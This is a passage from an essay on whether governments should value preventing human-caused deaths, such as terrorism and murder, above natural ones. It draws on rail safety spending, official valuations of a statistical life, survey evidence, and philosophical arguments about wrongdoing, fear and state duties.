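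People say they want a very different split. Bechtel and Mannino asked 2,618 Americans to divide $100 million between disaster preparedness and relief, and the median respondent gave 48 percent to preparedness. People who had lived through a disaster gave no more to preparedness than others. But respondents who read that preparation could have cut the cost of Hurricane Katrina from $100 billion to $7 billion gave about $6 million more, a rise of 13 percent. Some of the reluctance to prepare therefore seems to come from not knowing how well preparation works.

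Respondents in that survey were dividing a fixed sum, so their answers don't show whether they would pay more in total. Other surveys suggest they would. *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness* (Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, 2022) found that the American public was as interested in preparedness as in relief. The 2035 Initiative's summary of that work, *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, adds that voters wanted more money for both, while state legislators were more willing to spend on relief.

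Most Americans support disaster prevention even when it means higher taxes, less relief or cuts to other programmes, according to the abstract of a newer paper, *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, quoted in the blog post *Experts and the politics of disaster prevention*. Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026) reports the resulting advice to officials, which is that voters are unlikely to punish such spending if it is bipartisan, not wasteful and clearly explained.

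These findings are compatible with Healy and Malhotra's if voters want prevention but fail to notice it when they get it. People remember who sent them a relief cheque after a flood, but may never learn that a new levee kept their house dry. Supporting a tax in a survey is also easier than paying one, so the surveys probably overstate support. However, *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* also checks its findings against election results, which makes the support harder to dismiss as insincere.

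Politicians' fear of blame may therefore push counterterrorism spending above what the public would choose, while a lack of credit for disaster preparedness keeps spending on it too low. Both distortions make the public's premium for preventing human-caused deaths look larger than it is. But none of these studies asked people to choose between flood protection and airport security, so they don't show that the public values preventing the two kinds of death equally.

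### Rail and road safety in Britain

Rail safety offers better evidence, because engineers can estimate fairly well how many deaths a device will prevent. Comparing rail with road spending shows how much more governments will spend when an organisation is clearly accountable for the deaths. The comparison can't show a premium for human causes over natural ones, since road deaths are human-caused too.

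After a crash at Clapham Junction in London in 1988, a public inquiry recommended that British Rail, the state-owned operator, install automatic train protection (ATP). This system supervises a train continuously and applies the brakes if the driver goes too fast or is about to pass a red signal. Evans (2013), in *The economics of railway safety*, sets out its costs and benefits over 20 years. It would have cost £482 million and saved £32 million in damage and disruption, leaving £450 million to justify by the deaths and injuries prevented. At the value then used for a death, £784,000, those were worth only £25 million. The value would have had to be 18 times higher, or about £14 million, for the system to break even:

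(£482 million − £32 million) ÷ £25 million × £784,000 ≈ £14 million

A simpler calculation in the trade magazine StrategicRISK divides the cost by about 50 lives saved and also gives around £14 million per life. In March 1995, the transport minister rejected installing the system across the whole network. He told Parliament that the accidents it would prevent caused only about 3 percent of railway deaths and injuries, excluding trespassers and suicides, and that other measures would probably save more lives for the money (Hansard, 1995).

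Four years later, however, Parliament required a cheaper device, the Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS), which stops trains only at certain signals. The US Congress went further in 2008, after a crash in California killed 25 people, and ordered railways to install positive train control, the American version of automatic protection. The table shows the same calculation for all three systems, using Evans's figures.

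| System | Decision | Cost | All safety benefits | Value of a death used | Value needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATP, Britain | Rejected, 1995 | £482 million | £57 million | £0.78 million | £14 million |
| TPWS, Britain | Required, 1999 | £550 million | £99 million | £1.25 million | £11 million |
| Positive train control, United States | Required, 2008 | $13.2 billion | $674 million | $6 million | $165 million |

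Taken literally, the two British decisions imply that the government valued preventing a death in a train crash at somewhere between £11 million and £14 million, around ten times the road value. The range is approximate because the estimates use different price levels and discount rates. Some smaller projects cost far more per life saved. *The Price of Saving Lives* (Savage, 1993) cites an internal analysis of 250 safety projects that British Rail approved in 1991–92. About a fifth cost over £100 million per life saved, when the road value was £665,000.

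The public did not ask for the prevention of rail deaths to be valued many times more highly than that of road deaths. In the later British surveys, respondents valued the two about equally. Winslott Hiselius (2003), in *The Value of Road and Railway Safety*, reviewed the wider literature and also found no support for such a large difference.

Preventing a death costs more on the railways than on the roads, partly because railways are already very safe. Elliott (2009), in *Transport safety*, puts the British risk at 0.1 deaths per billion kilometres travelled by rail and 2.6 by car. But this doesn't explain why governments fund rail safety measures when cheaper road measures could save more people.

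Evans gives two reasons why they do. First, many railway managers and regulators believe they should prevent every preventable accident, and anyone who turns down an available safety device risks being blamed for the next crash, especially when the victims are innocent passengers. Second, British employers must by law reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable". In a 1949 case about a coal miner's death, a court interpreted this to mean that employers may refuse a safety measure only if its cost is in "gross disproportion" to the risk.

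That test made more sense in 1949, when nobody had tried to measure what people would pay for safety. The miner's widow received £984 in compensation, about £27,000 in 2009 prices, so a court weighing costs against such sums had reason to demand a wide margin. By 2009 the official value of preventing a death was £1.59 million, about 60 times higher, but the legal wording had not changed. Demanding gross disproportion on top of the modern value counts the need for generosity twice. Even this test doesn't fully explain the spending. *The development of road and rail transport safety valuation* (Jones-Lee and Spackman, 2013) describes a regulators' rule of thumb that costs may reach three times the benefits where each person's risk is low but an accident could have wider social effects. TPWS exceeded that ratio, costing more than five times its benefits.

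Congress departed more openly from the usual rules. The Federal Railroad Administration, which had to carry out its order, wrote that "Congress has in effect set its own value" on positive train control.

### Official values by cause of death

British Rail for a time used a higher official value for some deaths. According to Jones-Lee and Spackman, from 1994 it used the road value of about £715,000 for accidents in which people had a good deal of control, such as a fall from a platform. For accidents that could affect many people, where those at risk had little control or the risk was already high, it used £2 million, or 2.8 times as much. The multiplier came from experienced decision-makers, who judged how much the public would want to add for factors including dread, lack of control and blame.

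London Underground used the same £2 million. The early survey by Jones-Lee and Loomes gave this figure some support, since it found a 50 percent premium for preventing deaths on the Underground. But much of that premium came from the way the researchers averaged the answers. Suppose half of a group values preventing an Underground death twice as highly as preventing a road death, and the other half does the reverse. The average ratio of Underground to road is (2 + 0.5) ÷ 2 = 1.25, which looks like a premium for the Underground. But the average ratio of road to Underground is also 1.25, so the same answers appear to show a premium for the roads.

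To avoid this, the researchers later gave a score of 1 to the death each person valued preventing more and a fraction of 1 to the other, then compared the average scores. In the example, both kinds of death average 0.75, giving the correct ratio of 1. This method reduced the Underground survey's ratio from 1.51 to 1.16.

British officials gradually gave up the higher value. A minister told Parliament that by July 2002 the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, no longer encouraged any figure above the road value. According to Hansard, the change followed research on willingness to pay and evidence to the Ladbroke Grove inquiry. The Department for Transport already applied the road value to rail deaths when it assessed railway investments, according to another answer in Hansard. In 2003 the rail industry's safety board adopted the road value for all rail accidents.

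The board also considered a lower value for some victims. In a 2006 survey, people valued preventing the death of an adult trespasser taking a short cut 0.41 times as much as preventing the death of a responsible passenger. The researchers recommended using about 40 percent of the standard value for people who behave irresponsibly or illegally. The board kept a single value for everyone, apparently because it doubted it could defend the discount in law.

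As of 2013, the Health and Safety Executive's only exception to its single value was to double it for cancer deaths. This was not a premium for human causation. The same employer's negligence may kill one worker through cancer caused by asbestos and another in a scaffold collapse, but only the cancer death counts double. Jones-Lee and Spackman add that the higher value may partly reflect the long illness before death, and that the regulator had commissioned research on whether the delay between exposure and illness should lower the value.

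North American transport agencies have also moved towards a single value for preventing a death. Savage reports that the Canadian government once valued preventing a death at C$2.5 million in aviation and C$280,000 on the highway, but by 1993 used C$1.5 million for both. The US Federal Aviation Administration also used a slightly higher value than the highway agency until the whole Department of Transportation adopted a common one. The Consumer Product Safety Commission continued the trend when it withdrew its doubled value for children, although that multiplier depended on the victim's age rather than the cause of death.

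The EPA has decided to stop putting a dollar value on the health benefits of some air pollution rules. It still has to decide how strict those rules should be, and each decision will still imply a cost per death prevented. But without an official figure for comparison, it will be harder to notice if that cost is a hundred times higher for one cause of death than for another.

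## Arguments that a wrongful death gives more reason for prevention

Surveys and budgets do not agree on a ratio, and even if they did, that would not show that governments ought to apply it. The most direct moral argument for a premium is that a murderer wrongs the victim as well as ending a life. On this view, preventing a murder prevents both a death and a wrong, while stopping a deadly rockslide prevents only a death.

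### A murder or a rockslide

Two walkers are resting on opposite sides of a valley, each below a large boulder. On one side, a stranger is about to push the boulder down because he wants to kill the walker. On the other, rain has loosened the boulder and it is about to fall. Either boulder would kill instantly, and neither walker suspects anything. A climber has time to reach only one boulder. If she goes to the first, the stranger will see her and give up for good. If she goes to the second, she can wedge it in place. Both plans are certain to work, neither is any burden to her, and nobody else will ever learn what happened.

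This case removes most of the differences between terrorism and hurricanes. The walkers face the same odds of the same death, no news will frighten anyone, and the climber is a bystander who created neither threat but could prevent either. If she has more reason to stop the stranger, it must be because of the wrong he would do.

The philosopher Segev, in *Should We Prevent Deontological Wrongdoing?*, discusses a similar choice between preventing a wrongful injury and preventing an equal injury that nobody inflicts. He reports that people disagree about it. Even if everyone chose to prevent the wrongful harm, this would show little about how strong their preference is, because a tiny preference is enough to decide between equal harms.

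We can measure the size of the preference by changing the number of people at risk. Suppose two walkers are resting below the loose boulder, and we can save either both of them or one person from murder. Someone with a premium of exactly two would be indifferent, and someone with a premium of three would let both walkers die to prevent the murder. A government with a premium of two would prevent 100 murders rather than 199 rockslide deaths, so 99 more people would die.

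Segev considers a case with a smaller difference in harm, in which one victim will lose an arm through wrongdoing and another will lose an arm and a finger through misfortune. He thinks we should prevent the greater harm. If losing the finger makes the injury, say, a tenth worse, his judgment implies that preventing a wrongful injury is worth at most 1.1 times as much as preventing an equal injury caused by misfortune.

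If wrongdoing is an extra evil that anyone has reason to prevent, the reasons add up. Let D be the badness of a death and W the badness of the wrong:

premium = (D + W) ÷ D = 1 + W ÷ D

A premium of two therefore means that W equals D, so the wrong is as bad as the whole loss of the walker's life.

That is hard to believe when the wrong occurs without the death. Suppose the stranger's boulder is stuck fast, so he will push as hard as he can and fail, and the walker will never know. If W lies in what the stranger tries to do, a premium of two makes stopping his hopeless attempt as important as saving the other walker's life. Segev makes a related point about harmless lies and broken promises, which hardly seem worth preventing if preventing them would leave someone else seriously harmed.

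A defender of the premium can answer that a successful murder wrongs the victim far more than a failed attempt does. But potential victims may not care about that wrong as much as the premium implies. We can ask, for example, whether a walker would accept a 2 in 10,000 risk of dying in a rockslide to avoid a 1 in 10,000 risk of being murdered. Participants in the British study of dread made somewhat similar trades and dreaded murder most, but they may have been imagining the terror of an attack, which the walkers in the valley never feel.

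### Why a duty not to kill is not enough

The premium does not follow from the duty not to kill, even if that duty is stricter than the duty to save lives, as most people think. The duty not to kill concerns what each person does, and the climber kills nobody whichever boulder she chooses, but only allows one death or the other.

People who believe in such duties generally don't treat killings as events that everyone should minimise. McMahan (2009) explains in *Intention, Permissibility, Terrorism, and War* that they think it is usually wrong to kill one person even to prevent someone else from killing two. If the duty were meant to minimise killings, killing the one would be better. Segev notes that there may be no special reason to prevent killings by other people, or there may be one that the duty not to kill outweighs. The duty itself is consistent with either view.

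Segev argues that three common explanations of the duty don't help. The first is that doing harm is worse than allowing it, but a bystander who fails to stop a killer only allows harm. The second is that intending harm is wrong, but the climber who runs to the loose boulder doesn't intend the other walker's death. The third is that using people as a means is wrong, but she isn't using him.

The premium might rest instead on the victim's right not to be killed, but an example from McMahan shows why this doesn't follow easily. In it, you could save an innocent man from murder only by firing a gun whose recoil would break several of your bones. You are not required to suffer that injury to save him, but it would still be wrong to kill him yourself a moment before the murderer does, even if his organs would then save several other people. His right not to be killed is therefore much stronger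 than his right to your protection. The walker below the loose boulder also has some claim to rescue, and the example gives no reason to think his claim is weaker than that of a person facing murder.

*Shouldn't it matter to the victim?* raises the related objection that the difference between doing and allowing harm does not matter to potential victims in the right way. A premium meant to express concern for victims should reflect something they have reason to care about.

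Perhaps the climber should stop the stranger for the stranger's own sake. Segev considers the idea that we should protect other people's moral records, and Sinclair (2016), in *Preventing Optimific Wrongings*, mentions the moral harm that wrongdoers do to themselves. But if that were the reason for a premium of three, the climber would leave two walkers to die to protect a would-be murderer's moral record.

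Duus-Otterström and Page (2023), in *Defeating Wrongdoing*, defend priority for victims of unjust harm on different grounds. They reject the arguments that these victims suffer more, that helping them prevents future injustice and that it is good for the perpetrators. They rely instead on corrective justice, the idea that putting a wrong right is good in itself, regardless of whom it benefits. This fits someone who has already swallowed a murderer's poison and needs an antidote. It fits the climber badly, because if she stops the stranger in time there is no wrong to correct. Corrective justice therefore seems a better reason to spend more on treating the survivors of a bombing than on preventing the bombing. (Donors in the famine experiments tended to do the opposite, giving less when humans had caused the disaster.)

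### Optimific wrongs

The hardest cases for the idea that everyone has an extra reason to prevent wrongdoing are optimific wrongs, which are wrong acts with consequences at least as good as those of any alternative. A standard example is pushing a hiker off a footbridge into the path of a runaway trolley, which kills him but saves five people further down the track. *Should We Prevent Optimific Wrongs?* (Mogensen 2015) cites a large online survey in which only 11 percent of participants thought such a push permissible.

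Now suppose someone else is about to push the hiker and you can easily stop him. It seems that you should, although the five will then die. Mogensen feels the pull of that thought but argues against it. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Imagine that the hiker is already on the track. You could pull him clear, but the trolley would then kill the five. You don't have to pull him clear.
2. Stopping the push would have the same result, since the hiker would live and the five would die. In both cases, if you stand back, you allow a death rather than cause one.
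3. The important difference is that in the footbridge case someone is acting wrongly.
4. You therefore have to stop the push only if every wrong act gives you some reason to prevent it, beyond the reasons to prevent harm to its victims.
5. It is a mistake to value the prevention of wrong acts in that way.
6. So you may let the push happen.

The principle in step 4 means that W is above zero for every wrong act. Mogensen denies this, but his denial still allows a premium for some wrong acts. Someone could hold that murders, but not white lies, give an extra reason for prevention. They would still have to explain the difference without simply pointing out that murders do more harm.

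The footbridge also requires an implausibly large premium. If you should stop the push because murder is an extra evil, then preventing one murder must matter more than preventing five other deaths:

D + W > 5D, so the premium is greater than 5

The climber would then have to stop the stranger even if four walkers were resting below the loose boulder. That seems clearly wrong, and it conflicts with Segev's judgment about the arm and the finger, which implies a premium of at most 1.1. No fixed value of W fits both judgments. People who feel sure they should stop the push are probably responding to something other than an extra evil in murder.

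Sinclair offers one possible reason in his reply to Mogensen. He agrees that we do not generally do wrong by failing to prevent wrongs that would produce the best outcome, but argues that in key cases it is wrong to stand back *because* doing so will produce that outcome. He connects this with a reason not to endorse or acquiesce in harm to others. Someone who lets the push happen in order to save the five relies on the hiker's death in a way that someone too frightened to intervene does not.

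Segev finds a closely related view odd because it condemns a bystander who stands back to save five people but not one who doesn't care. Even if Sinclair is right, his argument doesn't support a premium in the valley, because the climber isn't relying on the murder to save the two walkers below the loose boulder. If she saves them, she would be just as glad if the stranger changed his mind.

The philosopher Lohmar offers another explanation in the conference paper *Solving the Problem of Optimific Wrongs by Reinterpreting Non-Consequentialist Duties*. Lohmar rejects the idea of an additional duty to prevent immoral acts, because we also think it is wrong to prevent killings by killing. He proposes that the duty not to kill weakens the reasons for a killing rather than adding a reason against it. On this view, the fact that the push would save five people is little or no reason to let it happen,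 so the ordinary reason to save the hiker outweighs it.

This explains why you should stop the push even if a murder is no worse than any other death. In the valley, nobody benefits from the stranger's crime, so there is nothing for the duty to weaken. The climber therefore has equal reason to prevent each death, and the premium is 1.

Segev doesn't settle on a solution. He suggests that the puzzle may be a reason to doubt that acts with the best consequences are ever wrong. That would also count against a premium, because if only consequences mattered, the wrong itself wouldn't make the death worse.

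### Rescue from killers or from poverty

States face a choice much like the climber's when they can spend money either on a war to stop a massacre or on saving poor people from disease cheaply. Oberman (2017) argues in *War and poverty* that having the second option can make an otherwise just war unjust. He notes that the most cost-effective programmes can save a life for $3,000 to $4,000, while the United States spent $1.1 billion on its 2011 intervention in Libya, which was a cheap war by recent standards.

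At $4,000 each, $1.1 billion would save 275,000 lives. Here is how many people the intervention would have to save from killers to do as well, at different premiums:

| Premium for preventing a killing | Lives the intervention must save |
|---|---|
| 1 | 275,000 |
| 2 | 137,500 |
| 10 | 27,500 |

The figures overstate the case for aid, because the cheapest opportunities would run out as spending grew. They also overstate the case for the war, because they ignore the people it would kill. Still, counting the prevention of a wrongful death double changes the comparison much less than the difference in cost does.

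Oberman's main argument concerns proportionality, the requirement that a war's bad effects not be excessive compared with its good ones. He imagines a state that has lost a worthless strip of land to an invader. With its outdated equipment, it could win the land back only in a long war that would kill a thousand of its citizens. New equipment would make the war short, with very few casualties, but would use up the money the state needs to prevent a famine that would kill a million people. He argues that these deaths count among the short war's bad effects, even though no soldier kills them. He counts such effects only when the state has a duty to prevent them. A rich state's war, for example, doesn't become disproportionate because the state could have bought everyone in the world a television instead.

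Some people think a life saved from killers should count for more than a life saved from poverty, because war prevents intentional harm, whereas poverty is natural or at least unintended. Oberman gives two replies to this view.

He first objects that violence, discrimination and misgovernment play a large part in causing poverty, and that some rulers, such as Stalin, have starved people on purpose. A premium for human-caused deaths would then apply to many of the people whom aid saves as well as to those whom war saves. This doesn't fully answer someone who wants a premium only for deliberate killing, since most deaths from poverty are not deliberate.

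His other answer is that the type of threat matters little or not at all. If you could save either 100 people from an arson attack or 101 people from a fire started by lightning, you should clearly save the 101. Some philosophers conclude that the type of threat is irrelevant. Victor Tadros suggests that it might break ties, so that we should save 100 people from arson rather than 100 from a lightning fire. Oberman doesn't choose between these views because they give almost the same results. Public programmes seldom save exactly the same number of people at the same cost, so a tie-breaker would hardly ever affect a budget.

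However, the arson example does not quite test whether we have more reason to prevent wrongful acts. If the fire is already burning, a rescuer can save the victims but cannot stop the crime. Someone who thinks that we should prevent wrongful acts could accept Oberman's verdict and still want to stop the arsonist before he strikes the match. In Segev's example of the arm and the finger, by contrast, the bystander can prevent the wrongful act itself, and preventing the greater harm still seems right.

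McMahan reaches a similar conclusion in *Proportionate Defense*. He imagines a state that can either fight a war that would save 10,000 innocent people from wrongful killing or eradicate a disease that would kill 100,000. He doesn't think that failing to save the disease's victims would make the war disproportionate, but he thinks the state may be morally required to eradicate the disease instead. He calls this controversial and stresses that the war would also kill soldiers and bystanders. The example is compatible with a premium of two, or even nine, and counts only against the much larger premiums needed to justify some actual spending.

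Oberman argues that people who are willing to make a sacrifice for others cannot justify a far less valuable use of it merely by saying that they prefer it. Suppose you have no duty to carry anything out of a burning building, because doing so could kill you. If you nevertheless risk your life, you may not rescue a parrot and leave a baby behind, however much you prefer parrots. Similarly, if curing diseases would be far more valuable than stopping killers, voters could not justify choosing the latter merely by saying that it is their money and their preference. The argument bears on any premium that rests on willingness to pay.

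Oberman doesn't claim that saving lives is all that matters. A state might also fight to deter aggression, secure territory and perhaps punish criminals, none of which poverty relief can do. These aims give a state reason to value a war's other achievements, but they don't justify counting each life it saves as more than one.

### Whether terrorism is different

Terrorism may be the strongest candidate for a premium, because many people find it more repugnant than other kinds of killing. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler argued in 2006 that terrorism is morally distinctive, though he didn't claim that it is worse than other violence against civilians. A terrorist kills some people to frighten others, and frightens those others to destabilise a society, so the dead are a "means to a means". Scheffler calls this a different "moral anatomy", and says that we can study how an evil is structured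 without ranking it against others.

Scheffler's view gives no direct reason to spend more, because a budget requires a ranking and his view does not provide one. The fear and disruption he describes are real harms of an attack, but an agency should count them separately, to the extent that they occur, and not count them again by raising the value of each life.

Berkey (2025), in *Terrorism and Moral Distinctiveness*, finds Scheffler's account plausible but incomplete. A businessman who kidnaps a rival's child to frighten her into closing her company also uses the child as a means to a means, so what sets terrorism apart must include its political aim. Berkey then imagines a group that falsely claims to have killed several missing citizens, who in fact died of natural causes or are still alive, and threatens to kill more unless the government changes a policy. The group has killed nobody,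 but it uses these citizens just as a terrorist uses his victims. If Berkey is right, the distinctive feature of terrorism can be present without any deaths, so it makes little sense to express its importance as a multiple of the value of each life.

Berkey thinks terrorists may be worse than people who commit otherwise similar killings, even if their acts are no worse. He finds it plausible that a person's intentions never affect whether an act is wrong, but thinks they reveal the person's view of others, likely future actions and character.

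This supports a premium even less than Scheffler's account does. A guard who turns a bomber away at the station door saves the passengers but leaves the bomber as ruthless as before. If he is likely to try again, the police have a strong reason to catch him, but that reason is the deaths he may cause later, which a good estimate of the benefits of an arrest already includes.

In his 2009 paper, McMahan defends the traditional view that intentions can affect whether an act is permissible. He compares two bombers who each destroy a military facility and the children's hospital beside it. One wants to destroy the facility and foresees the children's deaths. The other wants to kill the children to terrorise the enemy into surrendering. McMahan thinks it can be permissible for the first to drop his bombs but wrong for the second. But suppose the bombers are heading for different hospitals with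 equal numbers of children, and a rescue team has time to evacuate only one. It would be hard to justify leaving one group of children behind on the grounds that the man about to kill them has better motives.

Berkey also discusses two philosophers who do try to explain why terrorism is worse. Lionel McPherson points out that terrorists usually lack authority from the people they claim to represent, and Matthew Noah Smith notes that they threaten shared rules of war and the trust that supports them. Berkey objects that some terrorists have such authority, and that other acts can also damage those rules and that trust. His objections matter less for a budget, because a harm that usually accompanies terrorism is worth preventing even if it is not unique to terrorism. But McPherson's account strangely implies that passengers deserve less protection from bombers who have popular support. Smith's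 account describes another side effect, which an agency could value separately.

### Which deaths a premium could cover

The case for a premium is strongest when a bystander or government can stop a deliberate killing before the killer acts. Even then, the arguments support at most a tie-breaker or a small extra weight. Preventing a murder would be worth twice as much as preventing a natural death only if the wrong of the murder were as bad as the death itself, and none of the arguments comes close to showing that.

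Whether even a small premium applies depends on how a measure saves lives. Talking a would-be bomber out of an attack prevents both the wrong and the deaths. Blast-proof glass may save as many passengers, but the bomber will still have tried to murder them. Segev finds that the reason to prevent wrongdoing seems strongest when we persuade someone that an act is wrong, and weaker when we merely make the act impossible. If so, a premium would favour work with potential extremists over the barriers and scanners on which governments spend heavily, and an agency that applied one figure to every terrorism death would miss this difference.

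A premium per death fits negligence even worse. Suppose 1,000 dam owners skip the same inspection to save money, and one dam fails and kills ten people. All 1,000 owners did much the same wrong, and it was a matter of luck which of them killed anyone. Enforcing the inspections would prevent 1,000 wrongs and ten deaths, or 100 wrongs per death. A wall below the faulty dam would prevent the same ten deaths but none of the wrongs. The owner of that dam also didn't intend to kill anyone or use anyone's death for his own ends, so two of the main explanations of why killing is wrong don't apply to him. His negligence may be a reason to make him pay for the wall, but that concerns who should pay, not how much the lives are worth.

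A premium based on wrongdoing would not apply to all human-caused deaths. When an undetectable flaw causes a disaster at a well-run plant, nobody wrongs the people who die, so W is zero and the premium is 1, the same as for a rockslide, even though humans designed and built everything involved. The premium would also apply to some deaths that look natural, such as deaths in a famine that a government deliberately inflicts.

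## Arguments from fear, blame and the duties of the state

Unlike the climber in the valley, who acts in secret, real attackers act in public. A bombing frightens people who were nowhere near it, may reduce public trust in the police, and may encourage other attacks. Some people also think that a state's duty to protect its citizens from one another comes before its duty to protect them from natural hazards. Any of these could be a reason to spend more on preventing human-caused deaths, even if a murder is no worse than a death in a rockslide.

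### Wolff on rail safety

Wolff (2006), in *Risk, Fear, Blame, Shame and the Regulation of Public Safety*, asks whether Britain is irrational to spend so much more per life saved on rail safety than on road safety. In a survey he reports, about 1,000 people guessed how many passengers die in British railway accidents each year. Their average guess, excluding extreme answers, was 99, but the true figure was about six. The train protection system then under discussion would have cost at least £3.6 billion, or nearly £100 million per passenger saved, a figure even its defenders accepted. There were signs that the money already spent on rail safety could have saved perhaps ten times as many people on the roads.

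Caution can even cause deaths. After a broken rail derailed a train at Hatfield and killed four people, the rail industry imposed speed limits across the network while it checked the track. Trains became so unreliable that passengers drove instead, and by one estimate up to five more people died on the roads in the first month.

Wolff calls the case against this spending "the irrationality argument". It assumes that safety policy aims only to reduce the risk of death. If policy has other aims, spending that saves lives inefficiently need not be irrational. He considers three such aims, which concern fear, blame and shame.

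People pay to feel safe as well as to reduce their actual risk. One objection is that governments should correct false fears with information instead of buying equipment to soothe them. Wolff finds this attractive but doubts that it would work, because people distrust almost everyone who might inform them. The cheapest way to reduce anxiety might therefore be to spend a great deal on nearly useless safety devices. He suggests that some airport security, and perhaps the life jacket under an airline seat, are examples.

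Blame depends on how a danger arises. Wolff imagines house fires caused by rodents gnawing through a wire, a negligent electrician, or an arsonist. The deaths are equally gruesome, yet many people would want to deal with the arsonists first, even if safety checks on wiring would save more lives. One explanation is outrage, and another is uncertainty, since nobody can predict what will happen while a few arsonists are at large. But Wolff says killer sharks in shallow water create the same uncertainty, so uncertainty gives no special reason to prevent human-caused deaths.

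Shame affects the people who run or regulate a service. A train company's managers may spend more on safety than the rules require because they cannot bear to have the next crash on their line. Ordinary citizens can also feel ashamed when they learn that only a driver's response to a light and a bell prevents a collision.

Standard risk assessment multiplies a hazard, here the number of deaths, by its probability. Wolff proposes adding cause as a third primary variable, and treating fear, blame and shame as secondary variables because they are reactions to the primary three. He compares a train that derails because of bad track maintenance with one that hits a car that burst a tyre and went through a fence onto the line. The deaths and the odds may be identical, but people will blame the railway far more for the derailment. Analysts could try to account for this with a multiplier, as British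 regulators did when they doubled the value of preventing a cancer death. Wolff agrees that hazard and probability are not enough, but thinks multipliers are a crude way to include other factors.

He shows that a high cost per life saved is not enough to condemn a safety measure. Its defenders still have to say what else the money buys, and why nothing cheaper would buy it. He does not say that any of the extra spending is justified, and he leaves open that, once we understand all these reactions, we might decide to ignore them and save as many lives as we can.

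The expensive rail systems look hard to justify by that standard. In *Railway Safety*, Cartledge, an adviser to the official body representing British rail passengers, found no hard evidence that major train crashes deter people from travelling by rail, although terrorist bombs do. Fear is therefore a better reason to spend money on preventing bombings than crashes. Shame is a poor reason for public spending on either. A company may sensibly spend its own money on its reputation, but Cartledge notes that about half of the British railways' income came from the state.

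### Fear, trust and later attacks

Fear is a real harm even when the danger is small, because it is unpleasant in itself and makes people do wasteful or dangerous things. Sunstein and Zeckhauser give the examples of people who drive instead of flying and children who miss Halloween because of extremely rare incidents with razor blades. In *Probability Neglect*, Sunstein (2002) is generally wary of letting public alarm guide policy, but he accepts that a government may spend money to reduce fear if the relief is worth the cost. If better airport security would keep some travellers off the roads, an agency should count the road deaths this prevents among the benefits.

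An attack or accident can also damage trust in institutions. British regulators include this in what they call "societal concern", along with the political reaction to disasters that kill many people at once. Industry guidance presented to the International Railway Safety Council (2017) leaves such concern to government. But people can also lose trust after a natural disaster. Wolff notes that citizens may ask how their country let things get so bad that the disaster could happen. The damage to trust seems to depend on whether the authorities failed, for example by not maintaining a river wall or not watching a bomber.

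Unlike storms, human attackers respond to what happens, and this matters for a budget. A successful bombing may inspire imitators, and an arrest may deter them. Suppose that each bombing would kill five people, and that for every five bombings an agency stops, one more is deterred on average. Stopping one bombing then prevents an average of six deaths, and the agency should count all six.

Attackers' ability to respond can also make security less valuable, since a bomber may choose another target. Attackers also want to cause alarm. *Terrorism and Probability Neglect* (Sunstein, 2003) argues that terrorists seem to understand that frightened people give little thought to probability, and that terrorists can cause fear out of proportion to the danger. If so, a government that visibly spends more on preventing terrorism than on deadlier threats may be showing attackers that their method works.

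An agency that counts the fear a security measure relieves should also count the liberty and equal treatment it takes away. Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2003), in *Sacrificing Civil Liberties to Reduce Terrorism Risks*, asked Harvard law students whether airports should select passengers for searches partly by race and national origin. Among students told that they would not be singled out, 45 percent supported this when the alternative was a ten-minute delay for everyone, and 74 percent when the delay was an hour. Among those told that they would be singled out, 63 percent of white students supported it to avoid a ten-minute delay, compared with 25 percent of the other students, who numbered only 16.

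### Counting the same harm twice

These are all reasons to count more effects, not to value the same death more highly. Suppose an agency has $100 million to spend and values preventing a death at $10 million. Station security costs $20 million per death prevented, and river walls cost $10 million. Spending the money on the walls rather than the station would save ten people instead of five.

For the station to be the better choice, its other benefits would have to be worth as much as the five additional lives, or $50 million. Suppose the only such benefit is that five million commuters would feel calmer, and each would pay $6 a year for that. Their relief is worth $30 million, so the totals are:

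station: 5 × $10 million + $30 million = $80 million

walls: 10 × $10 million = $100 million

The agency should build the walls. But suppose it also doubles the value of preventing a terrorism death because people dread terrorism:

station: 5 × $20 million + $30 million = $130 million

The agency now chooses the station only because it has counted the public's fear twice, in the $30 million and again in the multiplier, and five more people die as a result.

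The multiplier would be a bad substitute for a separate estimate of fear, although using it that way would let an agency avoid counting fear twice. Fear, like outrage, is not proportional to the number of deaths. A bomb that fails to explode can terrify a city without killing anyone. A separate estimate also lets the agency treat both programmes fairly, since people who live beside a river that floods may be frightened too.

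### Whether the state owes more protection from people than from nature

The idea that a state's first duty is to protect people from each other has a long history. The seventeenth-century English philosopher Thomas Hobbes held that citizens trade obedience for protection. Friedman's respondents seem to have had a similar view, since they held the government much more responsible for terrorism than for tornadoes.

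One might try to support this with the distinction between doing and allowing harm. In *Doing, Allowing, and the State*, Hosein argues that a state's duty not to harm people is stricter than its duty to protect them, as it is for private individuals. In his examples, someone who fails to deflect a falling jar from your toe only allows the harm, and so does someone who fails to push away a man about to hit your toe.

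Like the climber, a government that fails to stop a bomber or build a river wall only allows the deaths. The stricter duty not to do harm therefore gives it no reason to prioritise preventing deaths from bombs over deaths from floods, although Hosein does not draw this conclusion.

His view does support extra spending to prevent deaths that the state's own agents would cause. He imagines a driver who has swerved onto the pavement and is about to hit a pedestrian. The driver must turn away, even if that means wrecking the car and failing to reach two people he was on his way to save. By the same reasoning, a government might have a stronger duty to fund training for armed police, whose stray bullets could kill bystanders, than to build a river wall that would save slightly more people. But this reasoning would not justify extra spending to prevent deaths that terrorists or private companies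 cause.

Hosein is replying partly to Sunstein and the legal scholar Adrian Vermeule, who deny that the distinction matters for states. They argue that if each execution deterred 18 murders, a state that refused to execute murderers would be as involved in the resulting deaths as it is in an execution. Hosein objects that if a driver lets five people drown because he would have to run someone over to reach them, he has not killed the five. The dispute doesn't affect the choice between bombs and floods. If Sunstein and Vermeule are right, the state is equally responsible for drownings and killings that it could have prevented.

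A more promising argument is that states restrict the force people may use to defend themselves against others, but usually let them protect themselves against floods. If you tie a man's hands and an attacker then breaks his legs, you share the blame. Perhaps states therefore owe people more protection from violence than from floods.

Hosein discusses this argument and denies that such limits make the state complicit in the violence. He says the limits are fair because they make everyone safer, and that many victims could not have defended themselves anyway. Permission to carry a weapon would not have helped a passenger on a train with a hidden bomb, for example. Hosein also considers a prisoner, who depends on the state because it has taken away his liberty. The state must protect him from other inmates, but it must also feed and clothe him, so its duty is not limited to human threats even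 where it has done most to stop someone looking after himself.

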